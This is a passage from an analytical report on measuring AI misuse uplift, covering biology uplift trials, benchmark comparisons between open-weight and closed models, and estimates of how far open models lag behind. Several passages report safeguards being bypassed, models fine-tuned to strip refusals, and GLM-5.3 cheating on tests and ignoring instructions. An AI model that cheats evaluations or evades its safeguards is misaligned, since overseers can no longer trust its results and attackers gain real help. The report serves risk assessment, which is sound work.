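Trials that measure scores need fewer people than trials that record only pass or fail, because a score gives more information about each person. If individual scores typically vary by about 13 points around the average, ten people per group are enough to detect a 25-point difference almost every time. This is why Anthropic's small trials could produce clear results when a laboratory trial of the same size could not.

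The table compares the trials with the 25-point limit. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published figures.

| Trial and measure | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4: plan score | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 25 to 51 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4: plan score | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 5 to 29 |
| Zhang and colleagues: average accuracy | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 7 to 22 |
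| Hong and colleagues: three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | −9 to 6 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | −2 to 29 |

The ranges for Anthropic are based on reading the "± 13%" beside its averages as the spread of individual scores. If it is instead the uncertainty of the average, the range for Opus 4 would be wider, from 2 to 74 points, and it would be unclear whether the model had crossed the limit.

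Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered, and it was for their purposes. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the result on the three central tasks is quite informative for a threshold of 25 percentage points, because a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected an increase in the completion rate from about 7% to 32%.

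The trial doesn't show whether the models were below a limit expressed as a ratio, such as a doubling of the success rate, because the confidence interval for the central tasks extends to a success rate 2.62 times as high with AI. A regulator with that limit would need more data, although one with a 25-point limit could treat the trial as evidence that the mid-2025 models were below it on this measure.

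For growing cells, the range includes both zero and 25 points. Under the rule Raman and colleagues propose for such cases, the developer would have to run a larger study. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 25 points, but the estimate fell roughly midway between zero and 25, so it neither confirms nor rules out an effect of that size.

Gupta and colleagues had enough participants to detect a 25-point difference in scores, and probably smaller ones. Technical specialists gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of leading to delivery of the weapon. The chance without the model cannot be below zero, so on those estimates the model added at most seven percentage points.

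A null result can have causes other than a small sample. Weak models probably explain part of the RAND and OpenAI results, since Anthropic's planning trials gave ratios of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Opus 4, released about three months later. Other null results are explained by a strong control group. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it, so AI could raise the success rate by at most 45 percentage points. A task can also be so hard that almost everyone fails, whatever help they have. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording intermediate steps, which is how Hong and colleagues found most of the benefits of AI in their trial.

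In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to expand its trials with people and work with outside groups on new tests. Larger trials would matter most near the upper threshold, which concerns replacing rare specialists.

### Why laboratory work gives smaller effects

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. tested novices with many of the same models from mid-2025. AI raised average accuracy about 3.5-fold in Zhang et al.'s trial and success on a typical task about 1.4-fold in Hong et al.'s. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory tests, and recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

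One reason for the gap is that a novice can hand in an AI model's answer as their own. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from the AI group were longer and had more of the step-by-step structure typical of language models, which suggests that many contained text written by the model. A grader who marks such a response is partly marking the model's work. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions by hand, and cells die if the technique is poor.

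Novices also struggle to notice bad advice. In Active Site's trial, the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert might have spotted the mistakes before ordering.

Some practical knowledge is easier to show than to describe, which may be why both groups valued YouTube highly. A control group that can watch a technique on video has a good substitute for some of what a chatbot offers. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so extra use alone probably would not have closed the gap.

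How much AI helps also depends on the time available. Over eight weeks, internet users could repeat failed attempts and catch up. If the trial had ended earlier, the AI group's six-day lead in growing cells could have appeared as a larger difference in success rates. A model might therefore mostly save time for someone with months to prepare, but enable someone in a hurry to finish work they otherwise couldn't.

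Laboratory trials are closer to a real attack than written ones, but they leave out important parts of it. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial therefore did not measure how much a model could help an attacker buy supplies or set up a laboratory, and that help might be substantial. Written trials such as Amazon's cover acquisition and delivery, but only on paper.

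It is also unclear how an effect in a trial translates into danger. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to prevent much of that uplift from increasing the risk. A trial result therefore can't simply replace the success probability in an expected-harm formula.

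The models in Active Site's trial were well over a year old by the end of 2026. GovAI recommends a new trial every six months, because long studies don't fit companies' model release schedules. It considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run the trials, a bigger obstacle than finding money.

### A third group with an open-weight model

A trial with two groups can measure uplift over the internet or over another model, but not both. In November 2026, the American developer Reflection chose to compare Beam, its first open-weight model, with another model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that was already public. The participants had no science background and no more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus,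 using only their assigned model.

Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but a single Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

That conclusion is about uplift in general, but the trial had no group with only internet access. The low scores still give it some support. Because scores can't fall below zero, Beam can't have raised the average in this sample by more than 0.4 points, or Kimi K3 by more than 6.6. But ten people are too few to reliably detect a model that helps only occasionally, and for a catastrophic weapon, those rare successes may matter more than the failures. If one in ten Beam users could score as highly as the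 best Kimi user, a group of ten would still have a 35% chance of including no such user.

A trial with three groups would measure both kinds of uplift:

1. The first group has the internet but no AI.
2. The second has the internet and the best open-weight model.
3. The third has everything the second has, plus the new model.

Suppose that a task is completed by 30% of a group with only the internet, 50% of a group that also has a public model, and 60% of a group that has the new model as well. The public model adds 20 percentage points, and releasing the new one would add another ten. A trial with only the first and third groups would measure an uplift of 30 points, while one with only the second and third would measure ten.

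The third group keeps the open-weight model because attackers could use it together with the new model. Both groups should have the open-weight model already set up, in a version without safeguards if one is circulating. Otherwise, the trial would overstate how much the new model adds.

Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview came close to this design, but its middle group used Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic can withdraw. Giving that group an open-weight model instead would show how much of the improvement was already available from a model that no developer can withdraw.

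The main difficulty is sample size. A new model usually gives less uplift over a good open-weight model than over a search engine, and detecting a smaller effect takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, a trial needs about 390 people in each group, five times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could reduce that number by using graded scores instead of pass-or-fail results, or by combining several tasks, but a laboratory trial would still be expensive.

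A small trial is especially misleading here because developers want to show that their model adds nothing. With few participants, a trial will probably show "no significant difference" from an open-weight model even if the new model is considerably more dangerous. The developer should have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is below the limit. In Beam's case, the observed difference favoured Beam, but the trial was too small to establish that it would hold in a wider population.

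Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and give exactly the same version to a new group of volunteers years later. They can't do that with the web, which changes every day, or with a closed model that its owner has retired. A saved open-weight model could therefore serve as a fixed point for comparing trials from different years, even after stronger models are released.

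## Comparisons with the best open-weight model

Trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare a new model with existing open-weight ones on the same benchmarks. These benchmarks test the models without human users, so a gap between two scores is only indirect evidence of uplift. But benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how capable the best open models are and how quickly they improve.

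### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company investigated whether attackers could modify the larger model until it reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

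OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed 2021 baseline, while the question about open models compares gpt-oss with the open-weight models people could already download in summer 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tested gpt-oss after it had been modified to refuse almost nothing and to be as capable as the researchers could make it in biology or cybersecurity. The modifications represented what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars might do. In biology, the paper compared the modified model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold.

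The table shows how the modified gpt-oss compared with the open models on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Subject | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
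| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in procedures that are not online | Significantly better than the other open models |

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on four further tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

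The researchers concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. They probably overestimated its lead, because they did not modify the other open models in the same way, and a determined attacker could have improved those too.

But on TroubleshootingBench, even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. This result is harder to dismiss because experts wrote the questions from procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. An evaluator who gave this test the most weight might conclude that gpt-oss extended what open models could do.

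The baseline also changed during the study. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its results compare gpt-oss with a weaker set of models than attackers could choose from in August.

In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, which outscored it on every test. Neither model could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had judged o3 well below High in this field, which suggested that gpt-oss was too. But without a comparison to other open-weight models, the study could not show whether gpt-oss would help hackers more than the models they could already download.

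OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Because both answers supported release, OpenAI did not have to choose between them. If gpt-oss had reached High when an equally capable open model was already public, the substitution argument would have supported releasing it, but the 2021 baseline would have required safeguards that no developer can enforce on public weights.

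The researchers similarly warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single large step, so they advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

People now use gpt-oss widely enough that it belongs in any open-model baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts gpt-oss's downloads from Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, at more than three million a month.

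### Comparisons for later releases

According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Some developers publish no risk comparison. *Beyond the Binary* notes that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it did not publish an assessment against its own safety framework. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Without a published assessment, outsiders could not tell whether the company had looked for alternatives to its model, or which ones.

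Reflection did make such a comparison for Beam in November 2026, using Kimi K3 as the baseline in its small trial with novices. Other developers publish many comparisons, but mainly to show how good their models are. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, reported results on 35 benchmarks when it announced the model in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

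Those figures help customers choose a model, so the developer wants them to show a large improvement over what customers already have. For a misuse threshold, the developer would have to compare its model with the best existing open one on dangerous tasks, and it would want regulators to see only a small improvement.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made this comparison for Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published it on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. The open-model baseline was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

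| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the program. Kimi K3 extended what open models could do, but it never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached about half the time.

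Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An open-weight model has therefore completed the simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues use for the lowest level of their proposed cyber threshold, although one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that it meets their standard.

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Only selected security partners had access at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

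In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says Z.ai was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is not fully independent, because Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai. Z.ai published the weights two weeks after the announcement.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2 and slightly above Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 but below both closed models.

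Kimi K3 is a better baseline than the closed models for measuring how much GLM-5.3 adds to what attackers have, because they could already download Kimi K3. The closed models are a poor guide because, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

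### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually measure how far an open model lags by finding the closed model whose results it matches and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The institute had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

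UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks a data analyst could solve to tasks that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

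The institute also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these, the 32-step attack later used to test Kimi K3, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then made no further progress. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The institute also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or struggled to carry out such a long plan.

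The institute had earlier estimated the gap at 4–8 months. However, the July analysis was the first it had published on the cyber gap, so comparing the two estimates does not show a trend. The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is better evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the institute describes the tests behind both figures as similar.

CAISI reached similar results for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matches Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, and in overall capabilities matches GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, lagged by about eight months. The table collects these estimates.

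| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
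| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ by a factor of four. Uplift over open models is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so a developer who relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks would estimate a quarter of the uplift that CAISI's figure implies.

CAISI's tests are probably the better guide. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some whose questions are not public. Developers can pick tests that suit their models, and public questions can end up in training data.

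On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Secrecy may not fully explain why the gap is larger on PortBench, since GPQA Diamond is easier and leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

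chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

A single ability score is convenient but can hide large differences between subjects. CAISI's score gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For a cyberattack misuse threshold, the relevant lag is the one in cybersecurity, which may be longer or shorter than the average lag.

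Older estimates of the lag were generally longer and less precise. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, put it at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed six months for that model and considered four the minimum, but thought it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice.

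All these figures measure how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already reached, which may not predict how long they will take to reach the next one. UK AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### A 30-point rise in ten weeks

GLM-5.3 provided part of the answer within weeks. ExploitBench scores for the three successive open models show how fast a moving baseline can rise. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 25 points above the best open-weight model on this benchmark.

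| Best open-weight model | Score | Score at which a new model crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 24 | 49 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 54 | 79 |

GLM-5.3, which scored 54, would have crossed the limit if Z.ai had released it before Kimi K3, but it would have stayed under because it came out a month after. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 would have allowed its competitor to release a more dangerous model, which would then have raised the limit for everyone by another 22 points.

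The limit is invented, and the scores don't measure human uplift. The score for GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, while the other two come from the government institutes. The scores are probably still comparable, because Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 (24.4) is close to the institutes' 24%.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

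In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They found that GLM-5.3 also has strong capabilities of this kind. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that it came close to Mythos Preview but did not fully match it. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so open models took four to five months to come near it. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of open ones, but the results from Japan and Irregular support the same conclusion.

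Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. An evaluator who looked only at the gap between models in September would miss this benefit of restricting Mythos Preview in April.

### Comparisons in biology

UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and nobody appears to have published a similar series of lag estimates for biology. SecureBio's public dashboard has more than three years of biology scores for models from nine companies. SecureBio reports that the leading models have passed its human expert baselines and are still improving, but it gives no overall figure for the lag between open and closed models.

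The gpt-oss study allows a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in 2025. On the SecureBio tests, the modified gpt-oss matched o3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. But gpt-oss was behind o3 on three of OpenAI's own four tests, so the lag may be longer than four months.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that open models may be closer to the frontier in science than in cybersecurity.

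| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the science benchmarks, FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond, but did much worse on hacking. If open models are similarly close in biology, where most weapons thresholds apply, the overall lag of eight months overstates how far behind they are in that field. But both benchmarks also cover physics and chemistry, and answering exam questions is very different from helping someone grow a virus.

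### What equal scores leave out

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models they compared with Kimi K3, because testers usually want to know the most a model can do. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks in the tests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

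An open model that refuses fewer requests can give an attacker more help than a closed model with a higher score. In a hypothetical case, a closed model could complete 60% of an attacker's tasks but refuses 90% of them, while an open model can complete 40% and refuses none. If the refused tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, the attacker completes 6% of all the tasks with the closed model and 40% with the open one. Anyone basing a release decision on the raw scores would wrongly conclude that the closed model helps the attacker more.

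Open-weight models can be far cheaper to run for the same result. UK AISI compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

A low cost per attempt matters most when an attacker can keep trying. A full attempt at one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus 4.5 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success with either model, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with Opus 4.5 and would almost certainly succeed with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

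This advantage is smaller in attacks on live systems, where failures can alert defenders. The gpt-oss researchers similarly consider repeated attempts feasible for searching published code, but think that needing them would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

Large open models are difficult to run privately. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware a severe obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Smaller models are easier to run but usually less capable, so the open model that scores best on a benchmark may not be the best one a given attacker can run privately.

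An average score can hide how reliably a model completes a whole task. Kimi K3, for example, completed the 32-step attack only once. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 cheated to reach some correct answers in Irregular's tests. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. A model that takes a shortcut in a test may be less useful against a real target, where no such shortcut exists.

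**Help for novices.** Two models with the same score may not help a beginner equally. One may explain its steps clearly, while the other confidently makes errors that only an expert would notice. The gpt-oss researchers list how often a model invents answers among the factors their scores did not capture. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices using AI often scored below the models working alone, so a model's score is an unreliable guide to what a beginner will achieve with it.

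### Whether open models need strong weapons safeguards

Anthropic began applying stronger biological safeguards to its closed models with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology. Neither company required proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon, and Anthropic was still unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold.

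No published test shows conclusively that an open-weight model has reached that level in biology. OpenAI found that gpt-oss had not, even in its worst-case form. Reflection reached a similar conclusion about Beam and Kimi K3, but its trial was too small to be conclusive.

Indirect evidence suggests that some open models have probably matched ChatGPT Agent and Opus 4, the closed models for which OpenAI and Anthropic first thought strong safeguards necessary. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2's overall capabilities match those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT Agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro does about as well on science questions as Opus 4.6, which is much newer than Opus 4. If these similarities extend to biology, the best open models of 2026 are at least as capable in that field as ChatGPT Agent and Opus 4. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that open-weight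 models could soon cross critical thresholds.

The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity, where at least one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has abilities close to those that led developers to restrict their own models. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its ability to build exploits, and GLM-5.3 is now nearly as good at building them. OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher than that model at finding flaws, though lower at exploiting them.

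Testers could answer more of the biological question by repeating the gpt-oss study with worst-case versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. They already have scores for o3, which OpenAI placed below High, and could add ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High. An open model that matched ChatGPT Agent on those tests would have reached the level at which OpenAI first applied its strong biological safeguards, even if it added nothing beyond what the best available open model already offers.
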